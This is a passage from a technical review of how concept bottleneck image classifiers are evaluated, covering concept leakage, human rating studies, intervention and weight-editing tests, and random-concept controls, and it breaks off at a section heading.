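There is some direct evidence that label-free models behave like this too. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), cited in the audit, reports that label-free CBMs' concept scores keep 87–90% of their value after the image region showing the concept is deleted. The scores must therefore depend heavily on the rest of the image. VLG-CBM's training encourages this dependence because its surrogate labels depend on the species.

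*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that when a concept set is incomplete, a model may need some leakage of extra information to be both accurate and open to correction. Under the audit, this argument applies to CUB, whose attributes are incomplete, but researchers should still identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Leakage remains a problem for explanations that list only concept names, because readers cannot tell that the model used other information.

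### Datasets without concept labels

Nearly all of these tests need true concept labels, which the standard versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet lack. Concept accuracy, LEAK, CTL and ICL all compare scores with these labels. An oracle head also needs the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes, which is easy to write for a red striped square but not for a golden retriever. Good results on CUB can't replace tests on these datasets, because the quality of surrogate labels depends heavily on the images, with Grounding DINO's precision at 0.97 on CUB and 0.18 on Shapes3D.

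Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a partial substitute for post-hoc CBMs that learn their concepts from a separate set of example images. A classifier tries to tell the embeddings of the example images from those of the task images. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the two sets is

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no mistakes. A theorem from research on domain adaptation limits the concept error on the task images to the error on the example images plus d/2, with further terms that Schmalwasser and colleagues treat as constant or negligible. No step requires concept labels for the task images.

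On Elements, a post-hoc CBM that learned its concepts from abstract patterns had a concept accuracy of 98% on those patterns but only 77% on the task images. Its class accuracy was 21% under the oracle head. The estimated distance predicted such failures, with a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. On CUB, with example images from Broden, the correlation was above 0.85.

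However, this method cannot check LF-CBM or VLG-CBM. Their surrogate labels describe the task images, so the two sets of images are the same and the distance between them is zero, even if every label is wrong.

For these models, someone has to label at least a sample of images by hand. LF-CBM has about 4,500 concepts on ImageNet, so checking each one on 100 images would take some 450,000 judgements, and a measured accuracy of 80% for a concept would still be uncertain by about 8 points either way. Rare concepts are even harder to check because a random sample of 100 photographs may not contain any examples of, say, "a red crest on the head". Labelling the highest-scoring photographs instead can show how many of them have a red crest, but not how many red crests the model missed.

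## Human ratings of concepts and explanations

Some researchers have paid people to check concepts on datasets that have no concept labels. Oikarinen and colleagues collected about 13,500 ratings from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, enough to rate every concept in their ImageNet model three times. But studies of label-free bottlenecks have asked raters several different questions, and good ratings on one question can accompany bad ratings on another.

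### Different questions about one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows an Arctic tern sitting on a pebble beach, with its legs hidden under its body. A bottleneck correctly predicts "Arctic tern" and lists four concepts:

| Concept | True of the species? | Visible in the photograph? | Good reason for the prediction? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small white bird with a black cap | yes | yes | yes, though other terns have one too | 0.2 |
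| red legs | yes | no | no, since they are hidden | 0.4 |
| breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia | yes | no | no, since no photograph can show it | 0.9 |
| pebble beach | no | yes | no | 2.5 |

The photograph and the contributions are made up, but the black cap and the breeding range are among the three highest-weighted concepts for this species in LaBo.

A rater who knows birds would accept the first three concepts as true of the species, while a rater who looks only at the photograph would accept the first and the last. Asking whether a concept is "relevant" is also ambiguous. The black cap is the most sensible reason to predict "Arctic tern", but the pebble beach contributed most to the model's decision. A rater who sees only the concept names can judge whether a concept is a sensible reason for the prediction, but not how much it contributed to the decision.

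Raters can also compare two explanations, but the one they prefer isn't necessarily good. If another model lists "a steering wheel" and "a wedding dress" for the same photograph, nearly everyone will prefer the list above, even though only one of its four concepts is a good reason.

### Ratings of single concepts

Yang and colleagues showed workers a LaBo concept and asked them to select the images it describes. They calculated two measures from the answers:

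factuality = images selected / 10 images of the class

groundability = images selected / 10 images with the highest CLIP scores for the concept

Factuality combines the first two questions in the tern example. If only four of ten tern photographs show the legs, "red legs" has a factuality of at most 40%, even though every Arctic tern has them. Groundability measures whether CLIP and people agree about a phrase. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the highest-ranked images for the concept "usually round" include both circles and stripes, so the name does not accurately describe what the model computes.

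Yang and colleagues sampled 20 classes from each of 11 datasets (CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so its sample must have been smaller) and took the five highest-weighted concepts of each class. Three workers rated each concept. The average factuality was 24.0%, so workers selected between two and three of the ten images per concept on average. Many true features are hidden in a given photograph, so this score does not mean that three quarters of the concepts were false. Yang and colleagues also note that the low resolution of the CIFAR images made the task harder. Still, 24.0% is weak support for their conclusion that the concepts are largely factual.

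LaBo's search for good concepts made little difference to this average. Factuality was 22.8% when Yang and colleagues instead picked each class's concepts at random from GPT-3's phrases about that class. Groundability was lower with the search than with random picks, which scored 22.5%. They suggest this is because the search favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to recognise. On ImageNet alone, the search improved both measures, and LaBo's concepts did better than ones taken from WordNet definitions or Wikipedia sentences.

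Workers could also mark a concept as unusable. On average, they marked 4.8% of LaBo's concepts as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they didn't know. Unfamiliar words make it especially hard to judge whether a concept is true. For example, one of LaBo's top concepts for the Barberton daisy gives its scientific name as "taraxacum officinal", a misspelling of the scientific name for the common dandelion. Most crowd workers lack the botanical knowledge to reject it.

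The ratings by Oikarinen and colleagues measure something closer to groundability. They added the study to their paper after the conference version was final. Workers saw the ten validation images that scored highest for a concept and rated how much they agreed that the concept's name accurately described the images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For comparison, workers also rated all 2,048 units in the last layer of the ResNet-50 backbone. These units have no names, so CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method, supplied the descriptions.

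| | Average rating | "Agree" or "strongly agree" | "Disagree" or "strongly disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM concepts | 3.91 | 76.4% | 13.5% |
| Units of the backbone | 3.65 | 65.2% | 20.1% |

Oikarinen and colleagues do not report how many workers took part or how often the three raters of a concept agreed. To check the ratings, four of the authors rated 100 units from each model without knowing which model a unit came from. Their averages were 3.66 for LF-CBM and 3.30 for the backbone, compared with 3.93 and 3.68 from the workers on the same units. The authors gave lower ratings, but both groups preferred LF-CBM's concepts by a similar margin.

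These results look much better than LF-CBM's concept accuracy in tests against true labels, such as the 56% it reached on the Elements dataset with CLIP's labels. However, the datasets differ, and the two tests measure different things. If "orange legs" ranks ten orange-legged birds highest and orders the rest at random, it will get an excellent rating even though most of its scores are wrong. The ten images may also share features other than the concept. If they all show the same species, a worker will agree that "orange legs" describes them, even if the concept layer recognises the species by its head.

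### Choosing the better of two explanations

In their second task, Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated explanations of individual predictions. Workers saw an image with explanations from two models and chose the more reasonable one. Each explanation listed five concepts by name but not their contributions. One explanation always came from the ImageNet LF-CBM. The other came from the ordinary ResNet-50 with a dense final layer, the same network with a sparse final layer, or an LF-CBM with a dense final layer. There were 350 images for each pair of models and three raters per image, for a total of 3,150 comparisons.

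Workers found LF-CBM's explanation slightly or clearly more reasonable in 64.2% of comparisons with the dense ordinary network and 65.2% of those with the sparse one. Some workers contradicted themselves, for instance by calling the explanations equally reasonable and then saying that the more reasonable one was more informative. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed all answers from workers who had done this at least once, the figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%. The most common reason for a preference was relevance to the image (selected about 80% of the time), followed by relevance to the prediction (60%).

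Three choices in the design limit what this preference means:

- The images were ones that all four models classified correctly. The study therefore shows nothing about explanations of mistakes, which people may need most.
- The lists included only concepts with a positive score and a positive weight. This leaves out the "NOT" entries that are common in LF-CBM's explanations on CUB.
- The ordinary networks depended on CLIP-Dissect for their concept names. A bad name could make their explanation lose even if the unit detected something sensible.

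Srivastava and colleagues followed the same design to compare VLG-CBM with LF-CBM and LM4CV. They sampled 200 images for each comparison and collected answers from three workers per image. An answer counted as 5 if VLG-CBM's explanation was strongly more reasonable, 3 if the two were equal and 1 if the other model's was strongly more reasonable. The average was 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV. (The paper also gives the other models scores of 2.67 and 2.62, but these are the same answers counted from the opposite end of the scale.)

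The paper prints 1.54 in brackets beside each average. If this is the standard deviation, opinions were sharply divided, with many answers strongly favoring VLG-CBM and many strongly favoring the competing model. Even choosing all five answers equally often would give a standard deviation of only 1.41. With 600 independent answers, the standard error would be about 0.06, so a preference of 0.33 is unlikely to be chance. But the answers are not fully independent if a few workers gave most of them, and Srivastava and colleagues report neither the number of different workers nor the agreement between them. In the checklist published with the paper, they state that it involved no crowdsourcing, although the study used Mechanical Turk.

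VLG-CBM's small lead over LM4CV is surprising, because LM4CV's concepts often contradict the photograph in the examples that Srivastava and colleagues print. Workers who compared each concept with the image should have preferred VLG-CBM by a wide margin. The printed examples may be unusually bad, or many workers may not have made that comparison. The results don't distinguish between these possibilities, because the study didn't include any explanations known to be wrong.

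Srivastava and colleagues left LaBo out of the study because its five listed concepts account for so little of the prediction, and workers could not have known this from the concepts' names.

### How many concepts people can check

Even conscientious raters make mistakes, and they make more when the list of concepts is longer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured this with 125 Mechanical Turk workers and photographs of places such as shops and homes. The model was an ordinary scene classifier, not a CBM. A separate linear model learned to predict the classifier's output from human concept labels, and its weighted sums of concepts served as the explanations.

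Workers in three of the groups saw a photograph with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each concept as present or absent. As they did this, the interface used their marks to calculate a score for each class. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each class. Workers in all four groups then chose which of four classes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Workers | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's output predicted |
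|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| example images | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Workers missed more than a quarter of the concepts that were present when they had eight to check, and over 40% when they had 32. Their time per concept fell from 2.2 seconds to about 1.4. The differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain because individual results had standard deviations between 25 and 29 points. If the standard deviations describe variation between workers, the 15-point difference between 8 and 32 concepts is a little over twice its standard error, but the 4-point difference between 16 and 32 could easily be chance.

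For the groups with concepts, the last column gives the accuracy of choosing the class that scored highest based on the worker's marks. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which correct marks would give the model's prediction, so any accuracy below 100% was due to errors in recognising concepts. Accuracy hardly depended on the number of concepts, and it was barely higher than with example images, which took less time.

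Workers also chose the length of explanation they preferred, after seeing how often explanations of each length matched the model's predictions. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%, which leaves about 12% for four, the only other option. Some workers wanted the list that matched the model most often, while others thought that small gains were not worth the extra concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts.

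The study supports comparing models at a low NEC in general, because people recognised concepts more reliably in shorter lists. But it can't show that an NEC of 5 is better than 8, because it didn't test recognition with fewer than eight concepts. More than half of the workers also preferred explanations with 16 or 32 concepts to shorter, less accurate ones. Most of them knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that developers who are debugging a model would accept even more concepts.

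The numbers are also not directly comparable, because Ramaswamy and colleagues counted all the different concepts in a set of explanations, while NEC counts the non-zero weights per class. If four classes share eight concepts, the NEC could be 8, with every class using all of them, or 2, with each class using its own pair. The concepts in their study were mostly household objects such as beds and sofas. Someone deciding whether a warbler has "white stripes above the eyes" may do worse with five concepts than these workers did with eight. An NEC of 5 is a reasonable convention, but their results don't support choosing it over 10.

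### Plausible lists from models that work differently

A program could classify birds with a linear probe and then print five phrases that GPT-3 wrote for the predicted species, which have no effect on the prediction. If raters see only correctly classified photographs, most of the phrases will fit, and the program may well score higher than a real bottleneck. A real bottleneck's list can include odd concepts because the model used them, such as the sea behind a gull, and raters may mark it down for them. Choosing models by their ratings could therefore favour explanations that hide a model's faults.

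Ramaswamy and colleagues' other experiments show how far a list can change without any change to the model. They explained the same scene classifier twice with the same method, using two different collections of labelled images. For the class "hockey arena", the first collection gave "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". The second gave "plaything" and "road". Raters would surely prefer the first list, but the classifier was identical in both cases. (A CBM's own contributions do not depend on a second set of images in this way, although its concept names still depend on whatever trained the concept layer.)

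A sensible list of concepts can also suggest reasoning that the model probably doesn't follow. One explanation of "bathroom" consisted of "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", which implies that the network recognises these objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well linear classifiers could detect each concept from a network's features, using average precision adjusted for how common the concept is. The objects scored 39.9%, 18.8%, 12.6%, 11.1% and 9.6%, so all five were harder to detect than the bathroom itself, which scored 43.3%.

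The same was true of birds, with a median score of 2.3% for 112 CUB attributes and 65.9% for the species. The gap may come partly from training, since the networks that recognised the classes had learned them directly, while the concept classifiers were linear layers on features learned for another task. Several weak detections can also add up to a strong one. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a network that names the species inferred it from the attributes, and a rater looking at the list of attributes would have no reason to suspect this.

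### Controls for a rating study

The simplest control is to include explanations known to be wrong. Researchers could shuffle the concept names in a trained bottleneck and show workers these lists mixed with the real ones, without telling them which is which. If real lists averaged 3.9 and shuffled ones 1.5, workers would clearly be checking the names against the images. If the shuffled lists averaged 3.5, the real lists' score would mean little. At the $0.08 per comparison that Oikarinen and colleagues paid, 600 extra comparisons would cost $48 before fees. Neither their study nor Srivastava and colleagues' included shuffled or random names.

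Random concepts are a weaker control if they come from the right class. Yang and colleagues drew theirs from phrases that GPT-3 had written for that class, so the comparison tests how well the search selects concepts, not how reliably the workers rate them. The random selection is also a useful baseline because it resembles the program that prints GPT-3's phrases after a prediction. Ratings support a bottleneck's explanation only if it is rated higher than such a list. For LaBo, the difference in factuality was only 1.2 points.

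Hiding the predicted class would keep workers from approving a concept because it fits the class name. Someone who reads "bobolink" and knows the bird may accept "black and white wings" without looking at the wings. Workers who compared explanations could cite relevance to the prediction as a reason, so they evidently knew the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues' ratings of single concepts avoid this problem because they involve no prediction, although workers can still recognise what the images show. Wong and colleagues withheld the class name in their debugging study.

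That study and Ramaswamy and colleagues' are the two that asked people to predict a model's output. This is a harder test than a rating, because the explanation has to help someone predict correctly. The test can still mislead if the model is usually right, because a worker who recognises a bobolink can predict the output "bobolink" without reading the explanation. The task therefore needs many images that the model gets wrong, and a comparison group of workers who see no explanation. The group shown example images in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study partly serves as this comparison, but those images are themselves a kind of explanation.

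Prediction tasks also need to include cases in which the explanation could fail. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose only photographs for which the explanation agreed with the model, so their task measured how well people can use a correct explanation. To test whether a bottleneck's short list of concepts is adequate, researchers would have to include cases in which unlisted concepts determine the class, and check whether workers who trust the list predict the wrong class.

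## Intervention tests

A rater who reads "orange legs" in an explanation cannot tell whether the model would have predicted the same species without it. Researchers can check this with an intervention, in which they change a score or a weight in the model and observe whether the prediction changes. They use three such tests.

- **Correcting a score** changes one concept's score for one image, for example because the model missed a bird's orange legs. If corrections make predictions more accurate, the final layer uses the scores at least roughly as their names imply.
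- **Editing a weight** changes the final layer W_F and therefore affects every image. If people choose edits by concept name and these edits improve predictions on new images, the names are a useful guide to what the weights do.
- **Removing concepts in order of contribution** deletes the largest contributions first and measures how many predictions change or how far accuracy falls. This shows whether the listed concepts account for the decision. The result would be the same if someone shuffled the concept names.

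### A correction that helps and one that hurts

Suppose that species A has orange legs and a black cap, B has grey legs and a black cap, and C has orange legs and no cap. Concept scores run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). If L is the score for "orange legs" and K the score for "black cap", the class scores are:

- A: 2L + 2K − 3
- B: 2K − 2L − 1
- C: 2L − 2K − 1

When the concept scores are correct, the model always predicts the right species. Given a badly lit photograph of A, it assigns L = 0.2 and K = 1 and therefore predicts B. When a person sees the orange legs and changes L to 1, the model predicts A.

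A second model hides information about the species in the same concept. Its score for "orange legs" is usually 0.6 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. With a threshold of 0.5, all three species still get the correct concept label. The final layer has learned to use these differences and ignores the cap:

- A: 10L − 3
- B: 0
- C: 30L − 19

This model also classifies typical photographs of all three species correctly. But it responds differently to the same correction of the same photograph:

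| Model | Score for "orange legs" | Class A | Class B | Class C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden information | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −2.6 | B |
| No hidden information | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | A |
| Hidden information | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | −13 | B |
| Hidden information | 1 | 7 | 0 | 11 | C |

In the second model, the correction increases A's gap behind the winner from one point to four. Changing the score to 1 would even make the model misclassify a typical photograph of A, which has a score of 0.6 and which the model otherwise classifies correctly. Entering 0.6 for the badly lit photograph would give the right species, but only someone who already knew the species would choose that number.

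### Choosing the new score

In this example, a score of 1 means that the legs are orange. CLIP's training does not set an equivalent value for CLIP-based scores, so a person can see that the bird has orange legs and still not know what number to enter. There are three obvious substitutes for this value.

LF-CBM misclassified an ImageNet photograph as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat, and gave the concept "a hat" a wrongly high score. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected the prediction by setting that score to zero. LF-CBM normalises its scores, so zero is the average over the training images. For a rare concept, the average is close to the score of an image without the concept, so zero works reasonably well for deleting it. Zero works badly for adding a concept, since an average score for "orange legs" does not indicate orange legs. In models that use raw CLIP similarities, such as LaBo, zero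 is not even the average.

To intervene on a concept, Koh and colleagues set its score to the 95th percentile of that concept's scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". How well these values represent presence and absence depends on how common the concept is. If half of all images show orange legs, the 95th percentile is an unusually high score even for an orange-legged bird. If only 1% show them and the scores rank the images correctly, the 95th percentile belongs to a bird without orange legs. Any concept unique to one of CUB's 200 species is this rare.

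An intervention can set a concept's score to its mean over images that show the concept. For orange legs, this gives a typical score for an image that shows them, but someone has to label the images, which also share features other than the concept. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images of the same class with and without a concept, on CUB and on MonumAI, a dataset of monuments. The two groups had almost identical average CLIP scores, with failure rates of 40–50%, and CLIP often scored images without the concept higher. If the mean for orange-legged birds is higher across all of CUB, much of the difference may therefore come from their species. Entering this mean could give the final layer information about the bird's species as well as its leg color.

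The choice can decide whether a correction appears to work. Suppose that 1% of images show orange legs and that a photograph's normalised score for the concept is −0.5. The correct class is 1.2 points behind, and its weight for "orange legs" is 0.5 higher than the leading class's. With made-up but plausible values for the other substitutes, the results are:

| New score for "orange legs" | Lead of the correct class |
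|---|---|
| −0.5 (unchanged) | −1.20 |
| 0 | −0.95 |
| 1.6 (95th percentile) | −0.15 |
| 3.0 (mean over images with orange legs) | 0.55 |

Only entering the mean changes the prediction. A paper that reports how often corrections succeed therefore needs to state which value the corrections used, and ideally report results for more than one value. The experiments below do not test the mean.

### Leakage and failed corrections

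Where true concept labels exist, researchers can replace all the scores with true values and measure the effect on accuracy. Parisini and colleagues use this to define an intervention score:

accuracy of a final layer trained on the true concepts − accuracy of the model's own final layer when it receives the true concepts

The first term is the best a linear final layer can do with the concepts, so a task too hard for such a layer doesn't count against the model. A score near zero means the model's own final layer works as well with true concepts as one trained on them. A high score means the model's layer depends on something the true concepts don't contain.

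They compared pairs of jointly trained CBMs on three synthetic datasets. The models in each pair had nearly the same accuracy:

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 99.3% and 99.5% | 99.0% and 99.1% | 0.000 and 0.301 |
| dSprites | 99.3% and 99.2% | 96.5% and 96.5% | 0.000 and 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 0.000 and 0.674 |

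Both models for 3dshapes score perfectly on the usual measures. Replacing each model's own concept scores with the true concept values leaves one model's accuracy perfect and lowers the other's by 67 points.

Their leakage scores predicted such failures. On six versions of the datasets, the correlation across models between concepts-task leakage (CTL) and the intervention score ranged from 0.55 to 0.84. For interconcept leakage (ICL), it ranged from 0.24 to 0.86. CTL was the more consistent predictor, which suggests that hidden information about the class harms interventions more than hidden information about other concepts does.

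Parisini and colleagues conclude that poor results after corrections always indicate leakage, but that good results don't rule it out. The first claim is less secure for a label-free bottleneck, where a correction to a CLIP-based score can also fail because the substitute value was wrong. The datasets they used avoid this problem because they have exact concept labels with values that the final layer can use.

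*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the problem affects ordinary CBMs too, even with human labels. Let c be the true value of a concept and z the model's score for it. Predicting what the model would do if the concept were present requires p(z | c), the distribution of scores given the concept's value. But in an ordinary CBM, z depends on the whole image. Training makes z predictive of c but doesn't penalise any other information in z, so the fact that the legs are orange does not determine the score.

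The usual procedure works backwards from the concept prediction. The model converts z to a probability with a sigmoid function, so one could look for the z that gives a probability of 1. That z is infinite, which is why Koh and colleagues used percentiles. Almudévar and colleagues object that this also ignores Bayes' rule:

p(z | c) = p(c | z) p(z) / p(c)

The correct distribution depends on p(z), which describes how common each score is. An extreme score may predict the concept with near certainty even if the model almost never produces it.

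If labels are available, one can at least estimate the mean of p(z | c), such as the average score of images of birds with orange legs. But this average also reflects everything else those birds have in common, so it doesn't show what would happen to the score if only the legs changed.

The proposed remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM), adds a penalty to the training loss. For a concept that is either present or absent, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the concept's score, z, and a target of 3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent. Random noise added to the scores makes small hidden differences harder to use. If training succeeds, z contains little information beyond whether the concept is present, and a person can correct it by entering 3 or −3.

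To measure what remains, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the models. They then calculated how much the scores reduce uncertainty about these attributes, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. These are the results for an ordinary CBM and for an MCBM with the strongest penalty:

| Dataset | Extra information: CBM | Extra information: MCBM | Class accuracy: CBM | Class accuracy: MCBM |
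|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the synthetic datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the concepts provide little information about the class, and the ordinary CBM classified almost perfectly only because its scores contained other information. The penalty removed this information, which also removed most of the accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider this loss of accuracy a defect, since the remaining accuracy is what the concepts can support.

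They also corrected increasing numbers of concepts on the three photographic datasets, either in random order or starting with the least certain. The ordinary CBM's error sometimes rose after several corrections, as in the example with hidden information. MCBMs with a weak or medium penalty benefited most from corrections. On AwA2, where all the models had little extra information, they responded to corrections in nearly the same way.

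The CIFAR-10 result matters most for label-free bottlenecks, because its concepts are 64 of the attributes that GPT-3 wrote for LF-CBM. The strongest penalty reduced the extra information by less than one point, from 18.5. The penalty also needs a concept label for every training image. With surrogate labels, it would move the scores towards the labels from CLIP or Grounding DINO. The person making a correction would then know which number to enter, but the concept could still be wrong.

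### Editing weights for all images

Oikarinen and colleagues sort LF-CBM's mistakes into four types: wrong or ambiguous class labels, missing concepts, wrong concept scores and wrong final-layer weights. Correcting the score for "a hat" addressed a mistake of the third type. To find mistakes caused by wrong weights, they looked for misclassified photographs whose concept scores seemed right.

In one example, the model mistook a hamper for a shopping basket. Hampers are more often woven, so they chose the concept "made of rope or string". They added an amount Δw to its weight for "hamper" and subtracted the same amount from its weight for "shopping basket". If the photograph's score for the concept is s, this changes the margin between the classes by 2 × Δw × s. To turn a deficit of a into a lead of b, the edit must therefore be

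Δw = (a + b) / (2s)

They usually chose b between 0.2 and 2, and they recommend checking each edit on validation images because the edit also changes the class scores of other photographs.

Five such edits changed ten of the model's 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation set and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the edits concerned only ten classes with 500 validation images, where a net gain of 21 correct predictions is 4.2 points. But these were the edits that a quick exploration had found to be beneficial. The paper does not say how many edits they tried or give results for equally large edits to other concepts, so it is hard to tell how much the concept names helped.

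Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested edits to post-hoc CBMs on a more serious problem. They trained classifiers on images with a misleading feature and tested them on images without it. In one case, every training image of a table also showed a dog. One edit, which they call pruning, sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. A second version also scales up the class's remaining positive weights until they add up to the total before pruning. With weights of 4 for "dog" and 3 and 1 for two other concepts, pruning would leave 3 and 1, and rescaling would turn them into 6 and 2.

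Averaged over ten such cases, the accuracies were:

| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Retrained on test-like images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| PCBM-h | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Pruning and rescaling achieved almost half the gain of retraining, without any new images. Most of that gain came from the rescaling, since pruning "dog" alone added only three points. PCBM-h benefited less, probably because its direct path from the embedding can still carry information about the dog.

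In these ten cases the researchers knew which concept was misleading. They also ran a study with 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, who did not. For nine similar cases, each volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune. They learned nothing about accuracy until they had finished. On average they pruned 3.65 concepts per case in 34 seconds. The table gives accuracy on the affected class:

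| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | Volunteers' pruning | Best pruning found by a search | Retrained on test-like images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| PCBM-h | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

All 30 volunteers improved the average accuracy, but only eight improved it in every case. The volunteers chose concepts by reading names and achieved over 80% of the gain from a search that used test-like images to choose the same number of concepts from the same ten.

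The comparison with random pruning makes this study unusually informative, because the random pruning removed the same number of concepts from the same ten as the volunteers did. If someone had shuffled the names among those ten concepts, the volunteers would in effect have been pruning at random, so their 11.5-point advantage is good evidence that the names helped them find harmful weights. But it is evidence of only a rough association between the names and what the concepts detect, because a concept called "cat" that responds to living rooms could be just as worth pruning from the class "keyboard" as one that detects cats. The table gives accuracy only for the affected class, so it doesn't show whether the edits made the model worse at recognising other classes.

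Schrodi and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest the edits for mistakes on the first ten ImageNet classes. For each mistake, they gave it the photograph and the main concepts with their weights, and told it to correct the prediction without affecting others. Its edits were often too strong and caused new mistakes. They therefore multiplied each edit by a factor between 0 and 1 and searched for the best factor on the test set, and they describe the result as an upper bound. Searching on the training set gave similar results and always corrected the prediction for the original photograph, but sometimes caused errors on others. They show two successful corrections but report no overall success rate, so the experiment shows that such edits can work but not how often.

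### Removing the largest contributions

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use removal in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* to test a model that explains CLIP's own classifications. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the class names. Their model converts the image's embedding and each class name's embedding into scores for LF-CBM's concepts. It then multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds up the products, so each product is that concept's contribution to the total.

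On ImageNet100, removing the ten concepts with the largest contributions changed 16.9% of predictions, while removing ten random ones changed 1.4%. This difference is expected, since a class loses more of its score when its largest contributions are removed. The other 83.1% of predictions stayed the same without the top ten concepts, so for most images the concepts at the top of the explanation were not necessary for the decision, and the many smaller contributions were enough, as with LaBo.

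Comparing the removal of the top ten concepts with the removal of ten random ones shows whether it matters which concepts are removed. Both sets come from the same real vocabulary, so the comparison can't show whether the concepts mean anything. Testing that requires a model whose concepts are all meaningless.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) included such a model. The paper's own method, SupCBM, has no trained final layer. A fixed table records which concepts GPT-4 listed for each class, and the class score is the sum of those concepts' probabilities. This is meant to make the model distinguish classes only by the concepts that differ between them.

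One intervention test removed concepts in order of importance, using a bottleneck with purely random concepts as a control. With the top 10% of its concepts removed, the control still had about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and about 90% on a flower dataset.

Random concepts can also produce a steep fall, so a steep fall is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful. A flat curve on its own shows only that the remaining concepts contain enough information about the class. The flower result may reflect a backbone that already separates the species well. The shape of a removal curve alone is not enough to judge a bottleneck, and curves from different datasets are not comparable. The useful comparison is with random concepts on the same dataset, with the same backbone, number of concepts and sparsity.

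### Influence without meaning

The same caution applies to score corrections and weight edits. In a linear final layer, changing a concept's score changes the class score unless the concept's weight is zero, and changing the weight does so unless the concept's score is zero. This is true whatever the concept is called, so a change in the class score shows that the concept influences it, but not that the concept's name is right.

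Take the electric ray that Schrodi and colleagues' model classified as "stingray" by a margin of 0.32. The list of concepts they gave GPT-4o includes "blue dotted ray skin", with a score of 2.45, and a concept with a score of 1.19 whose name is just a question mark. To put "electric ray" ahead by 0.2, the formula for Δw gives these edits:

- "blue dotted ray skin": (0.32 + 0.2) / (2 × 2.45) = 0.11
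- "?": (0.32 + 0.2) / (2 × 1.19) = 0.22

Both edits correct the prediction. The concept without a name only needs an edit about twice as large.

Improvement on other photographs is stronger evidence, but it doesn't require meaningful concepts either. An edit changes each photograph's margin in proportion to its score for the concept. Photographs of hampers tend to have similar embeddings, so they would have similar scores on many random projections. An edit that corrects the classification of one hamper photograph could then correct others, even if the concept it uses has nothing to do with rope or string.

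Random concepts are therefore a necessary control for all three tests. To test weight edits, people could choose concepts by name in two bottlenecks, without knowing which has its real names and which has shuffled names or a random projection. They would get the same number of attempts on each, and researchers would count corrected and newly wrong predictions on images not used to choose the edits. To test score corrections, researchers could substitute the same values into both models on images with known concept labels. These corrections should make a meaningful bottleneck more accurate, but help a random projection much less or make it worse.

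Sun and colleagues tested removal on a bottleneck with meaningless concepts as a control. The score corrections and weight edits described here did not include this control, and the random pruning by Yuksekgonul and colleagues comes closest to it.

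## Controlling a comparison between concept bottlenecks

Comparing a bottleneck with one that uses random concepts shows how much it gains from meaningful ones. Comparing two real bottlenecks is harder, because they usually differ in more than their concepts. Knab and colleagues found two papers on CBMs from 2020 and 50 from 2025, and consider the methods hard to compare without a common framework. A new model may be more accurate because it has a better backbone, more concepts, a denser final layer or more careful tuning. Its backbone may also have learned the task's classes beforehand.

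### The backbone and the vision-language model

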